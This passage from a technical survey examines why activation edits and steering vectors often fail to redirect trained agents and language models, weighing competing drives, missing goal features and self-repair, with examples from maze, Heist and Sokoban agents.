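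Another set of 200 levels has a more natural ceiling. In these levels, the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs later, and the unedited agent solved none of them. When the researchers made it stand still for a few steps first, giving its network more time to compute, it solved the vast majority. They then tried to get the same result with edits. A path edit marked the corridor entrance as a square the agent would step onto, and a box edit marked the box as one it would push out of the way. In layer 2, the path edit was highly successful, while the box edit did no better than random weights. In layer 3, the box edit was much more successful than the path edit. A team that had tried only the box edit in layer 2 might have decided that the agent doesn't plan where boxes go.

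### Steering vectors that backfire on some inputs

Researchers have studied variation between inputs in more detail in language models, where they can easily test an edit on hundreds of prompts. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested steering vectors in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behavior, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. They made each vector by averaging the difference in activations between answers that show the behavior and answers that don't. They measured how much the vector raised the model's score for the answer that shows the behavior relative to the other answer.

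On average the vectors moved the scores in the intended direction, but on about a third of the questions they moved them the wrong way. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behavior. A positive average can therefore hide many inputs on which the vectors have the opposite effect. The test was also lenient, counting any shift in the right direction as a success, even one too small to change the answer.

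Braun and colleagues also made vectors for the same behavior from seven types of prompt. The vectors often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), yet they performed about equally well. So a success rate doesn't identify a feature, because vectors with little in common can have similar success rates.

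Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, separated two kinds of failure that a single success rate combines. They steered three small language models toward 150 concepts, such as using emojis or mentioning machine learning, on 50 prompts, producing 1.4 million responses. Another model classified each response as lacking the concept, expressing it coherently, or no longer answering the prompt sensibly. They excluded cases where the unedited response already showed the concept, so the no-edit baseline is zero.

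As the edit got stronger, failures of the first kind became rarer and incoherent responses became more common, so the success rate rose and then fell. The range of strengths that worked varied greatly between concepts and somewhat less between prompts. Across all strengths, the success rate was between 11% and 23%, depending on the model and the type of vector.

Those figures would be much better if researchers could pick the strength separately for each prompt. Fan and colleagues use this rule to set an upper limit, counting a prompt and concept as a success if any strength works. For one type of vector, that allows 45 attempts. This is a reasonable test of whether an edit *can* work, but a fair baseline would give random vectors 45 attempts as well.

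### What predicts whether a vector works

Several teams have found that the activations used to build a steering vector help predict how well it will work. Braun and colleagues found two good predictors: how consistently the differences between matching and non-matching answers point in roughly the same direction, and how well the two groups of activations are separated along the steering vector. Behaviors that scored higher on these measures had larger effects and fewer questions on which the vector backfired.

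Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the steering vector, and the denominator is the total variance of the activations within the two groups. The ratio is high when the groups are far apart compared with their spread. It had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, defined as how quickly the model's preference shifts as the vector gets stronger.

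To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations with a known feature direction. The ratio closely tracked how well the steering vector matched that direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. It was much less related to the number of other active features, and unrelated to how much the features overlapped. This suggests that many vectors fail because they only roughly match the right feature's direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai caution that all of this is correlational, and that a third factor could explain both the ratio and the steering.

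In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer study of the same 36 question sets, Braun (2025) argues that steering is unreliable because a steering vector moves every activation by the same amount in the same direction, which works poorly if the model represents the behavior non-linearly. The evidence doesn't clearly favor this explanation over the possibility that the vector points in the wrong direction. Braun found that other linear classifiers could separate the two groups of activations even when they overlapped along the steering vector. That might suggest a better straight direction exists, but with 1,000 training activations in 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups.

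Steering success also depends on the layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) takes a language model's activations at an intermediate layer and applies the model's final step, which turns activations into a choice of word. If this already gives the right word, a simple steering vector at that layer usually works. Across 24 pairs of concepts and five models, the rank correlation between this measure and the effect of steering was 0.86 to 0.91. For a more varied set of tasks, it was only 0.18 and not statistically significant, so the measure may not be useful for comparing very different concepts.

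Billa distinguishes layers where the concept is absent, layers where it is present in a form the final step can't yet read, and layers where the final step can read it. In two models, a vector meant to change the answer "London" to "Paris" had no effect at the middle layer but worked at a later one. The method would be hard to apply to the maze agent because the agent outputs moves, not cheese locations.

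These measures mostly predict which behaviors and layers are easy to steer, not which inputs will fail. To predict failures on individual inputs, Fan and colleagues compared the model's activations with and without the edit over the first few words of each response. They used these comparisons to train a classifier to predict whether the response would lack the concept, succeed or become incoherent. When the vectors were averages of the kind Braun's team used, the classifier scored about 0.8 out of 1 for concepts it had trained on and 0.72 for new ones. The direction in which the edit moved the later activations was more informative than the distance. The classifier was most reliable on incoherent responses, getting at least 87% right, but it mistook 20% to 37% of successes for edits that were too weak.

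## First reading: the agent has competing drives

Researchers can find every feature of a goal, move its target perfectly, and still see the agent go elsewhere because something else attracts it more. If this explains all of an edit's failures, the researchers lack only goal completeness, meaning they haven't found all of the agent's goals.

### A choice rule for two drives

At a fork, let $g$ be the pull of the edited goal toward one branch and $r$ the pull of a rival drive toward the other. If these are the network's scores for the two moves, softmax gives the probability that the agent follows the edited goal:

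$$P = \frac{e^{g}}{e^{g} + e^{r}} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(g - r))}$$

The chance that the agent pursues the edited goal depends only on the difference between the pulls. Equal pulls give a 50% chance, and each extra point in favor of the edited goal multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

The table applies this rule to three equally common types of maze, which differ only in the rival's pull. The figures are success rates per decision.

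| Rival's pull | Complete edit or real target ($g = 2$) | Edit missing half the pull ($g = 1$) | Exaggerated edit ($g = 4$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 73% | 98% |
| 2 | 50% | 27% | 88% |
| 4 | 12% | 5% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 35% | 79% |

The complete edit includes every feature of the goal, but it works only half the time on average. The real target has the same pull, so it should fail to draw the agent in the same mazes and equally often.

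If the agent has competing drives, steering should also fail mostly where the rival drive is strong. This is weaker evidence, because an edit that misses half of the goal's pull would fail mostly in those mazes too. The mouse's failures far from the route to the top-right corner therefore fit both explanations. The comparison with real cheese showed that the corner's pull explains only some of those failures.

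The exaggerated edit averages 79%, well above the natural ceiling of 50%. Researchers could get this result just by doubling the strength of a complete edit, so exceeding the ceiling doesn't mean they have found more of the goal.

The rule can also produce an agent that is nearly all-or-nothing. If every pull is five times as large, the complete edit almost always succeeds against the weakest rival and almost never against the strongest.

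All of this assumes that the edit changes $g$ but not $r$, which may not be true when several targets share the same channels.

### The Heist agent's preference for the blue key

In Heist, the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, and each key opens a lock on the way to the gem. For the 2026 Heist study, a master's thesis project at the University of Cape Town, the author trained a network with five convolutional layers for about 800 million steps, until it mastered the game. The author then put the agent in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first in 93% of trials.

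Adding the same number to every activation in a layer, a surprisingly crude edit, worked much better than steering vectors. In a late layer called conv4a, adding 4.8 made the agent take the green key first in 94% of trials. The best result for the red key in that layer was only 52% of trials, after subtracting 5.8.

The author suggests that this is because red is always the last key in training, so the agent has the strongest bias against taking it first. That would be a case of competing drives. Under the choice rule, a rate of 52% would mean that the edit made the red key's pull about equal to the combined pull of everything else.

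But this bias can't be the whole explanation. In an earlier layer, conv2a, adding just 0.30 raised the red key's rate to 75%. The best rates for the gem were 50% in the first layer, 12% in conv2a and 3% in conv4a. The agent and its training were the same each time, so these rates depend heavily on the edit.

To show that the keys and the gem share channels, the author recorded the activations at every step as the agent walked through a T-shaped maze, with each of the four objects in turn at the end of the arm. A channel's average activation rose and fell almost in parallel for all four objects, with correlations averaging 0.93 in conv4a, but it stayed at a different level for each.

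Each channel could still have been a mixture of separate features for each object. This was tested with sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity as a larger set of features, only a few of them active at once. Like the channels, the new features responded to several objects at different strengths.

The author calls the mechanism *spatial gating*. Strongly negative activations cover the parts of the maze that the agent still needs to visit. When the agent collects an object, the activations around that spot rise to nearly zero. In one conv4a channel, the average went from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end. Adding a positive number to the whole layer therefore makes the game look further along than it is, as if the agent already had the blue key and needed the green one. This explains the result for green but not for red. Red comes after green, so a larger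 positive number should have worked, but in conv4a the agent went for red only when the author subtracted a number, and the author isn't sure why.

To test spatial gating more directly, the author set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross. The agent could still walk into those arms, but it always went to the remaining one. After the author shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms, whatever was in them. Zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough, and leaving out just one of the 13 lowered the success rate by up to 25%.

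The choice rule predicts this result if zeroing an arm removes the pull of a competing target. With no competing targets left, the agent should go to even a weakly attractive one. But the edit acts on locations rather than objects, so it doesn't show that the agent has a separate drive for each object. The agent may have learned just one sequence for reaching the gem, and the zeroed arms may have looked to it like places where it had already finished.

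The author also set a single channel to a chosen value at one location. Different values in the same channel could draw the agent to different objects, but most of the values that worked were beyond the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal activity. The author therefore treats these results as evidence of what the network's weights make possible, not of how the agent normally chooses. Zero is within the normal range, so the author considers the zeroing experiment stronger evidence.

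### Several drives or one goal with changing weights

Mini and colleagues were working from *shard theory*, developed by Quintin Pope and Alexander Turner, when they concluded that the mouse has several goals. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the research center CHAI, describes human values as influences on decisions that form through reward and become active in particular contexts. For example, if telling a joke makes a friend smile, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke. This contributes to a lasting influence, or *shard*, concerned with friendship.

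LawrenceC, who wrote a longer explanation of the theory, describes shards as making bids to a planner. If remembering juice has often led a baby to make plans that ended in juice, reward will strengthen the tendency to remember juice at useful moments. Shards are simpler than agents because they don't plan, and some are inactive most of the time.

If trained agents have competing drives, it is very hard to establish that all of an agent's goal features have been found. An edit to the known features could succeed in every test and then fail in a new environment that activates a drive nobody had seen.

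*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* looked for context dependence inside a maze agent. It found that proximity to the cheese had the most influence in the later layers, particularly the layer just before the output that estimates future reward. This would make sense if being near cheese activates a cheese shard. But an agent with only one goal would also need to represent how close the cheese is, so the result doesn't favor either view much.

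Alternatively, the mouse may have a single goal whose weights on cheese and the corner vary with context. A commenter on Turner's post about the corner vector proposed a simple example, in which the mouse gains value as it moves up or right and gains 10 more for finding the cheese. We can't use success rates to distinguish this view from competing drives. The choice rule depends only on $g - r$, so two drives with pulls $g$ and $r$ give the same probabilities as one goal that values the cheese branch $g - r$ more than the corner branch.

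A mouse with one fixed goal should rank cheese against the corner consistently throughout a maze, after allowing for distance, whereas a mouse with separate drives activated by nearby objects could reverse its ranking along the way. Grietzer and Turner weakly suspected that the mouse's priorities shift in this way. They also noted that data from decision squares can't show this, because detecting a shift requires observing the mouse at more than one point in the same maze.

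Edits also provide some evidence for competing drives. When Mini and colleagues subtracted the cheese vector, the mouse usually headed for the top-right region instead, so its attraction to the corner doesn't depend on its attraction to cheese. This fits two drives well, but a single goal that is the sum of two terms would produce the same behavior.

Some of the competition between drives may result from the particular way the mouse was trained. A commenter on Grietzer's follow-up post offered an even-odds bet that a more advanced training algorithm, DreamerV3, would produce an agent that reached the cheese in over 90% of test mazes. Turner said that result would be somewhat surprising, and noted that even an agent trained with cheese anywhere in a 15 by 15 region sometimes went to the corner.

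Whether researchers can claim feature completeness depends on how they count goals. Suppose they have found every feature that draws the mouse to cheese. If cheese and the corner are separate goals, the researchers have achieved feature completeness for cheese. If the two are parts of one goal, they have found only some of its features, because the features that draw the mouse to the corner belong to it too. They can avoid the problem by claiming to have found "all the features that draw the mouse to cheese", which means the same thing on either view.

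### Can a rival drive explain any failure?

One objection to this reading is that researchers can always explain a failed edit by assuming a rival drive. In the choice rule, if an edit with $g = 2$ succeeds 20% of the time in one maze and 70% in another, rivals with pulls of about 3.4 and 1.2 fit the results. If researchers can choose a different rival for each maze, the rule can fit any success rates between 0% and 100%, including those of an edit that missed half the goal's features. Even a failure that depends on context may not involve a rival, because some channels in a Sokoban agent matter only when it isn't pushing a box.

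The single-goal view has the same weakness. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* points out that when an agent chooses one course of events over another, an observer can always construct preferences that fit by ranking the chosen course higher.

Mini's team expected the mouse to have a cheese goal and a corner goal, so when it went to neither, they treated the maze as an exception. They later decided that this was a mistake and that the mouse's goals were richer than those two. Turner found that adding the corner vector sent the mouse to the corner in several such mazes. This suggests that the corner goal had been too weak there, but it doesn't identify what outweighed it. Proposing a third drive would explain little unless it also predicted something new.

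To answer the objection, researchers need evidence of the rival drive that doesn't come from the failures it is supposed to explain. They have such evidence for the mouse's drive toward the corner. The regression on unedited runs shows the corner's influence, and so does the mouse's behavior after the cheese vector is subtracted.

Brown and Young show how to measure the strength of a competing drive from behavior alone. They put their maze agents in new mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. They then gave each object a single score and used the logistic choice rule to predict an agent's choices from the difference between the two objects' scores. Across 108 agents, scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

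The agent could have failed this test. If it chooses A over B 88% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, then under the rule it must choose A over C 98% of the time. If it usually chose C over A instead, no set of scores could fit its choices. And because only 24 scores have to account for all 276 pairs, it is hard to explain each failure by inventing a new rival. The 90% figure is lenient, though, because it counts a predicted rate of 55% as correct even if the true rate is 95%. Predicting how often an edit will succeed would also require getting the size of the preference right.

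Brown and Young also predict preferences from an agent's training history. They describe each object by a list of features $\phi$, such as being red or being a cross. In the simplest case, an agent starts with all values at zero and trains on one goal object, $\phi_g$. Another object, $\phi'$, then has the value

$$V(\phi') = \frac{1}{\tau} \cdot \frac{\phi' \cdot SS^T \phi_g}{\|S^T \phi_g\|^2}$$

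Here $1/\tau$ is the value the agent places on the goal. The fraction measures how similar the other object is to the goal. The matrix $S$, which the researchers fit to the data, lets some features count more than others. In these agents, shape generally mattered more than color. If the goal has a value of 4 and the fraction is one half, the other object has a value of 2, and the agent should choose the goal 88% of the time.

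The full method uses 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents in a larger dataset. It predicted preferences better than a version that considered only the latest training stage. Brown and Young also fitted it only to agents with one training stage, and it still worked on agents with two. A researcher could use such a method to estimate the strength of a competing drive before making any edits. Brown and Young have tried it on only one type of network and one kind of maze, with a single training run for each agent's sequence of goals.

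Measurements from one agent may not apply to another, even if their training was nearly identical. *MultiSTEVE-1s* compares similarly trained agents that follow instructions in Minecraft. They were about equally capable on familiar tasks, but in one unfamiliar setting, one agent killed villagers less than 5% of the time and another nearly 50%. Under the choice rule, the difference between pulls must change by almost 3 to move from 5% to 50%. If a rival's pull rose by that much, an edit's success rate would fall from 88% to below 30%. So researchers should measure the rival in the same agent they edit.

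The cleanest test would train an agent on two known goals and edit only one of them. Researchers could measure how strongly each goal drives the agent beforehand and predict where the edit should fail. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this, though a few come close. Brown and Young trained agents on two goals but didn't edit their activations. The Heist agent pursued several objects, but always in the same order and on the way to the same gem. *Policy Gradient Steering* edits a gridworld policy to make it prefer one of two routes, but training taught the policy only to reach the goal at the end of both routes.

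An earlier project, *Looking for Goal Representations in an RL Agent*, trained an agent better suited to the test. During training, the high reward alternated between a blue key and a purple key, and every level contained exactly one of each. If an edit to the blue goal failed, the purple key would be the obvious competing goal, and researchers could measure how strongly it attracts the agent by moving it around in unedited runs.

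## Second reading: only some of the goal features were found

An edit can fail even in an agent with a single drive if researchers change only some of the features that encode its goal, because the rest still steer the agent toward the old target.

Training doesn't force a network to represent its goal in only one place. Editing all eleven of the maze agent's cheese channels redirected the agent somewhat better than editing one.

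### The shared-carrier model

Suppose the mouse is at a fork where one branch leads to the old target and the other to the new one. The goal has a total pull of $g$, and an edit changes the features that supply a share $f$ of it. Those features now pull toward the new target with strength $fg$, while the unedited features pull toward the old target with strength $(1-f)g$. The net pull toward the new target is

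$$fg - (1-f)g = (2f-1)g$$

and softmax turns this into a success rate per decision:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(2f-1)g)}$$

The table uses $g = 4$. The last column shows what happens if researchers also remove the old target. The unedited features then have nothing to point to, so the net pull is just $fg$.

| Share of the pull edited | Net pull | Success, old target present | Success, old target removed |
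|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.4 | −0.8 | 31% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 69% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 96% | 97% |
| 1 | 4 | 98% | 98% |

When the features found account for about half of the pull, missing even a few more lowers the success rate a lot. Going from 40% of the pull to 60% more than doubles the success rate, because each feature the researchers add stops pulling the wrong way and starts pulling the right way.

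Missing a small part of the pull barely lowers an edit's success rate. An edit that misses a tenth of the pull succeeds 96% of the time, and a complete one succeeds 98% of the time. Telling these apart reliably would take about 1,000 trials of each, so a team with a 96% success rate could easily believe it had found all the goal features.

Missing features are even harder to notice when the old target is gone, because half of the features are then enough for 88% success. Mini and colleagues removed the cheese when they measured redirection over whole mazes, so their test was not very sensitive to missing cheese features. Even so, the edit did worse than real cheese.

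A stronger edit can also hide the fact that some goal features were not found. If researchers find features that account for 40% of the pull and triple their strength, the net pull becomes 1.2g − 0.6g = 0.6g, and success rises from 31% to 92%.

The share $f$ measures pull, not the number of features, so one channel out of eleven could supply half of the total pull. The share may also change with the situation. If an edit covers 90% of the pull in half of the mazes and 40% in the others, it succeeds 96% of the time in the first group and 31% in the second, for an average of 64%. An agent with a rival drive that is active in only some mazes would produce a similar pattern.

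### Reading the Sokoban agent's plan directly

The best evidence about missing features in a trained agent comes from Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels that their network carries from one step to the next. In 20 of them, a high value at a square means the agent will push a box from that square in a particular direction. Another 10 do the same for the agent's own movements, and 29 combine several directions. The team calls these 59 the *path channels*. Of the other 37, eight hold only the agent's next action, eight mainly mark the targets, and 21 have no clear meaning.

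Taufeeque and colleagues give two reasons why the network has several channels for each direction. First, a convolution can move information only one square at a time, so having channels in several layers lets a plan spread faster. Second, some channels hold moves up to about 10 steps ahead while others hold moves 10 to 50 steps ahead, so the network can plan to push one box right across a square and, later, another box down across the same square.

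The team then edited channels on 10,000 steps to change the agent's next action. They compared the results with those of edits based on probes, the method Bush and colleagues had also used.

| What the edit changed | Success per decision |
|---|---|
| Agent movement, using a probe | 20.7% |
| Agent movement, using the channels | 53.2% |
| Box movement, using a probe | 82.5% |
| Box movement, using the channels | 86.3% |
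| Box and agent movement, using the channels | 88.1% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Next action, across the whole grid | 99.7% |

These rates use a lenient definition of success. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), who report the probe results in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without getting a box stuck. Averaged over directions, their rates were only 49.3% for boxes and 7.1% for the agent. The later study also counts a success if any alternative works.

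Using the channels directly made agent-movement edits more than twice as successful but improved box edits by less than four points, with a margin of error of about two points on each figure. The later paper's explanation is that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. If so, the probe edits failed both because they changed some of the wrong channels and because they missed some of the right ones.

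The earlier paper suggests a cause that fits the shared-carrier model better. The edits changed only the square where the box or agent was, so the rest of the grid still held information that contradicted the new plan. On this explanation, the missed features would be other squares in the same channels, so a team could identify every relevant channel and still edit only part of the plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues suggest another explanation for the 53.2%, that the agent-movement channels affect behavior only when the agent isn't pushing a box. They didn't score steps with and without a push separately, so they don't know whether the edit nearly always works when there is no push. But if this were the whole explanation, editing the box and agent channels together should almost always work, because the edit would include whichever set mattered at that step. It worked only 88.1% of the time.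 Some of the failures may come from the 29 combined channels, which also carry directions and which this edit didn't change. The paper gives no score for an edit that includes them.

The team also tested whether the path channels were necessary. At each step, they erased what these channels had kept from the previous step and let the network recompute the channels from the current image. The agent then solved 57.6% fewer levels. It solved 10.5% fewer when they did this to the other 37 channels, so those channels contribute too.

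Disabling a random 37 of the 59 path channels reduced performance by 41.3%, slightly more than the 36% or so expected if damage were proportional to the number of channels. If the path channels were spare copies of each other, the drop should be well below 36%, because the remaining 22 could take over. This suggests that most path channels do work that the others can't replace, so failing to find a few of them matters more.

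### A 99.7% success rate without a goal

The most successful edits in the table changed channels that hold only the next action. The last part of the network computes the agent's move from these channels, so every plan and drive must act through them. Editing them is much like choosing the agent's move for one step, which would work equally well whether the agent had one goal, several or none.

In the shared-carrier model, this edit has $f = 1$ because it acts after all the separate influences are added together, so it can't show whether researchers have found the features that supplied those influences. A near-perfect success rate per decision is evidence of a complete goal edit only if the edited features represent a target and not just a move.

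A useful check is whether the agent keeps going to the new target after the researchers stop editing. Even the plan edits in the 2024 paper usually failed this check. Once Taufeeque and colleagues stopped imposing a worse plan, the network generally formed a better one and followed it. The agent's goal of putting boxes on targets hadn't changed. If that goal has its own features, they are more likely to be in the channels that mark the targets, which none of the edits in the table changed.

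Labeling nearly all the channels hasn't fully explained the agent either. Taufeeque and colleagues don't know how it decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving its starting position by one square sometimes changes which plan it chooses.

### Patching one layer or every layer

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported a more extreme contrast in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, in a text-based grid world. The model reads a grid in which letters mark its position and the goal, reasons briefly, and names a move.

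For the patching experiment, the researchers made pairs of 7 by 7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal. They kept only pairs in which the two grids shared no best move and the model chose a best move on both. They then copied activity from one run into the other at one of three layers, patching either the whole grid, only the changed squares, or the markers just before or just after the model's reasoning.

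None of the 456 single-layer patches changed the move. Patching all the layers at once always did, as long as the team patched the text of the grid or the last token (a word or piece of a word) before the answer. In 144 control runs, the same move was right for both grids, and the patched model always made it. So patching doesn't seem to have disrupted the model in general.

The all-layer patch probably included all the goal features, but only because it included nearly everything. The model computes its answer from the last layer's activity at the token before the answer, so copying every layer at that token also copies the answer. This patch would work in any such model, however it represented its goal. Patching every layer across the grid text is close to showing the model the other grid. The all-layer result is therefore more like an upper limit on what patching can do than evidence about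 which features represent the goal.

The result of 0 out of 456 is also less informative than it looks, because the test counted only changes in the chosen move. After reasoning, the model is almost certain of its move, so $g$ is large. With $g = 20$, patching a layer that supplied 30% of the pull would change the move only about once in 3,000 runs. Each tested layer could therefore carry a substantial part of the goal. A more sensitive test would measure how much each patch changed the moves' scores.

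Arghal and colleagues conclude that the relevant information is distributed across layers. Some of it might also be in the model's written reasoning. If the reasoning already names a move, later layers could read it from the text again after the patch, and the text would act as an unedited goal feature. This applies only to agents that write down their reasoning.

A small neural network trained on the middle of the three layers alone could locate the goal to within two squares on average, even in 15 by 15 grids. But patching that layer never changed the move, so finding a place where an agent's goal can be read does not guarantee finding one where it can be changed.

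The model also responded to something other than the goal square. In one set of grids, Arghal and colleagues included a key but no door for it to open. The model picked up this useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. About 97% of all its moves were optimal, so only around 2% were detours toward the key, and up to half of random moves would also bring the model closer to a key. Still, in other grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67% of the time.

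The team guesses that the model associates keys with progress in games. If so, editing every feature of the goal square would still leave the model's attraction to keys in place. The patching experiment used grids without keys, so keys can't explain its results, but in a grid with a key, researchers could easily mistake the key's effect for that of a missing goal feature.

### When other components make up for an edit

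The shared-carrier model assumes that editing one feature leaves the others unchanged. In language models, other components often change in ways that partly cancel the edit, which researchers call *self-repair*.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). They replaced the output of one attention layer, which moves information between words, with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer then contributed more to the original answer, and some late layers that normally weaken the leading answer weakened it less. When the edited layer was in the middle of the model, these changes made up for most of the loss.

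Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, other components have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the other components made up for more than the loss.

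Some self-repair has a mundane cause. Language models divide their activity by its overall size before computing the answer. Removing a component often reduces that size, so the division amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this could account for about 30% of self-repair.

Other cases seem to involve backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied how the small language model GPT-2 completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for choosing "Mary". The model's preference for the correct name over the other is normally 2.57, and removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

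A search of the unedited network might never find such backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in its activity, in its local influence on the output, and in the effect of ablating it alone. Their solution is to remove the components already found and then look for others whose importance has grown:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ ablated after removing } S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ ablated alone})$$

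Here $S$ is the set already found, $u$ is a candidate, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures how much ablating $u$ changes the model's output. Ranking GPT-2's heads by this score separated the backups from other heads with an accuracy of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact network reached 0.67. When the team removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, accuracy fell to 0.40, so the method depends on starting with the right set.

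These backups make it harder to define a complete set of goal features. A dormant backup has no effect on the unedited agent's behavior, so it seems odd to count it among the features through which the goal acts. But if it starts steering the agent toward the old target once researchers edit the main features, the edit will fail as if they had missed a feature. They could reasonably leave the backup out when explaining the agent's ordinary behavior, but not when trying to change its goal.

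### Backups or counterweights

In a competing account, *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that what looks like self-repair comes from *counterweights*, components that always oppose the edited one, rather than from anything switching on. Suppose a main component contributes +3 to an answer and a counterweight contributes −1, for a total of 2. If researchers remove the main component, the counterweight has nothing to oppose and drops to zero. The total falls by 2 instead of 3, so a third of the damage appears to have been repaired.

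To test this, they changed the main component gradually while four language models judged statements true or false. They describe another component's contribution as

$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 when the main component has its normal value, 0 when it carries no information about the verdict, and −1 when it has its value from a matching statement with the opposite verdict. The constant $a$ is the part that doesn't depend on the main component, and $\gamma$ is negative for a counterweight. A backup that switched on only after damage would stay flat and then rise, but the responses were close to straight lines. Of 81 components, 52 behaved as counterweights, and another 16 moved in the same direction as the main component.

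A counterweight makes ablation look weaker than it should but needn't make redirection fail. If researchers change the main component from +3 to −3, the counterweight goes from −1 to +1 and the total goes from 2 to −2, the same complete reversal that moving the real target would produce. A backup that gets its information from the original input is more of a problem for redirection, because it can keep supporting the old target.

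Ahmad and colleagues also provide a real example of incomplete editing. In each model, they replaced the values of one or two main neurons with their values from the opposite statement. This reduced the model's overall preference for the original verdict by 53% to 57% but didn't reverse it. In the shared-carrier model, editing a share $f$ of the original pull lowers it by $2f$, so these neurons would supply only 26% to 28% of the pull. Although these are by far the most important neurons the team found, researchers would need to edit roughly twice as much of the pull to change the average verdict.

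It isn't clear which account of self-repair is right. In the GPT-2 circuit where other researchers had identified backups, Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads, and seven behaved as counterweights. But *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports signs of both processes in another language model. As the researchers removed ten heads one at a time, the opposition from some components faded almost to nothing, while the response of backup heads grew. The backups didn't respond this way when the researchers cut only the direct connections from those ten heads to the backups, so their response must depend on an indirect route.

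All of this evidence comes from language models. If self-repair is common in maze or Sokoban agents, finding every feature active in the unedited agent won't guarantee redirection.

### Why a partial effect doesn't prove that other features exist

Statisticians have a similar problem when they study *mediation*, where one thing affects another through a third. For example, a gene variant might affect a trait by changing the amount of some protein. If the variant's effect disappears after researchers account for the protein, the protein fully mediates the effect. If some of the effect remains, researchers call the mediation partial and usually conclude that there is another pathway.

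This conclusion can be wrong if they measured the protein poorly. Gastonguay, Keele and Churchill (2023), in *The trouble with triples*, explain the problem using correlations. If $M$ fully mediates the effect of $X$ on $Y$, then

$$r_{XY} = r_{XM} \times r_{MY}$$

Error in measuring $M$ lowers both correlations on the right side of the equation but doesn't change the one on the left. The equation then fails, and $X$ seems to affect $Y$ directly.

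For instance, suppose the true mediator has a correlation of 0.8 with both $X$ and $Y$, so $r_{XY} = 0.64$. If the researchers' measurement has a correlation of 0.9 with the true mediator, they will observe 0.72 for each of the other correlations. The standard formula for the remaining direct effect gives

$$\frac{0.64 - 0.72 \times 0.72}{1 - 0.72^2} \approx 0.25$$

which is 39% of the total effect. The mediator appears to carry 61% of the effect when it actually carries all of it.

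More data doesn't solve the problem. Gastonguay and colleagues simulated 100,000 datasets with full mediation and realistic measurement error. With 200 observations per dataset, their method wrongly indicated partial mediation 39% of the time. With 5,000, it did so up to 88% of the time, because the larger sample made the spurious direct effect easier to detect.

Researchers can read a neural network's activations exactly, but they can be wrong about which combination of activations is the feature. If they only approximate the feature, as the single values written into the cheese channels may have done, the edit has only part of the effect. They would then need to describe that feature better, and searching for a second one would be a mistake. Testing the edit in more mazes would measure the partial effect more precisely without revealing its cause. In Sokoban, a team with only the probe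 result for agent movement might have inferred that most of the agent's plan was somewhere else.

The opposite error is also possible. *Mediation Analysis Demonstrates That Trans-eQTLs Are Often Explained by Cis-Mediation* (Pierce, Tong and colleagues, 2014) found in simulations of gene activity that a variable can look like a mediator just because it is correlated with the real one. Edits protect better against this error, since changing a channel that merely tracks the cheese should not affect where the mouse goes, but they don't protect against a badly described feature.

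Statisticians can correct for measurement error if they know how large it is. *Consequences of and Remedies for Unaccounted-for Random Measurement Error in Mediation Analysis* (Hayes and Lunney, 2025) describes software that does this when the user enters the mediator's reliability, such as 0.7. To make a similar correction for an edit, researchers would need to know how closely the edit matches the feature the network uses. In an ordinary trained agent, they have no independent way to know that.

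## Third reading: the edit puts the network in states it never reaches by itself

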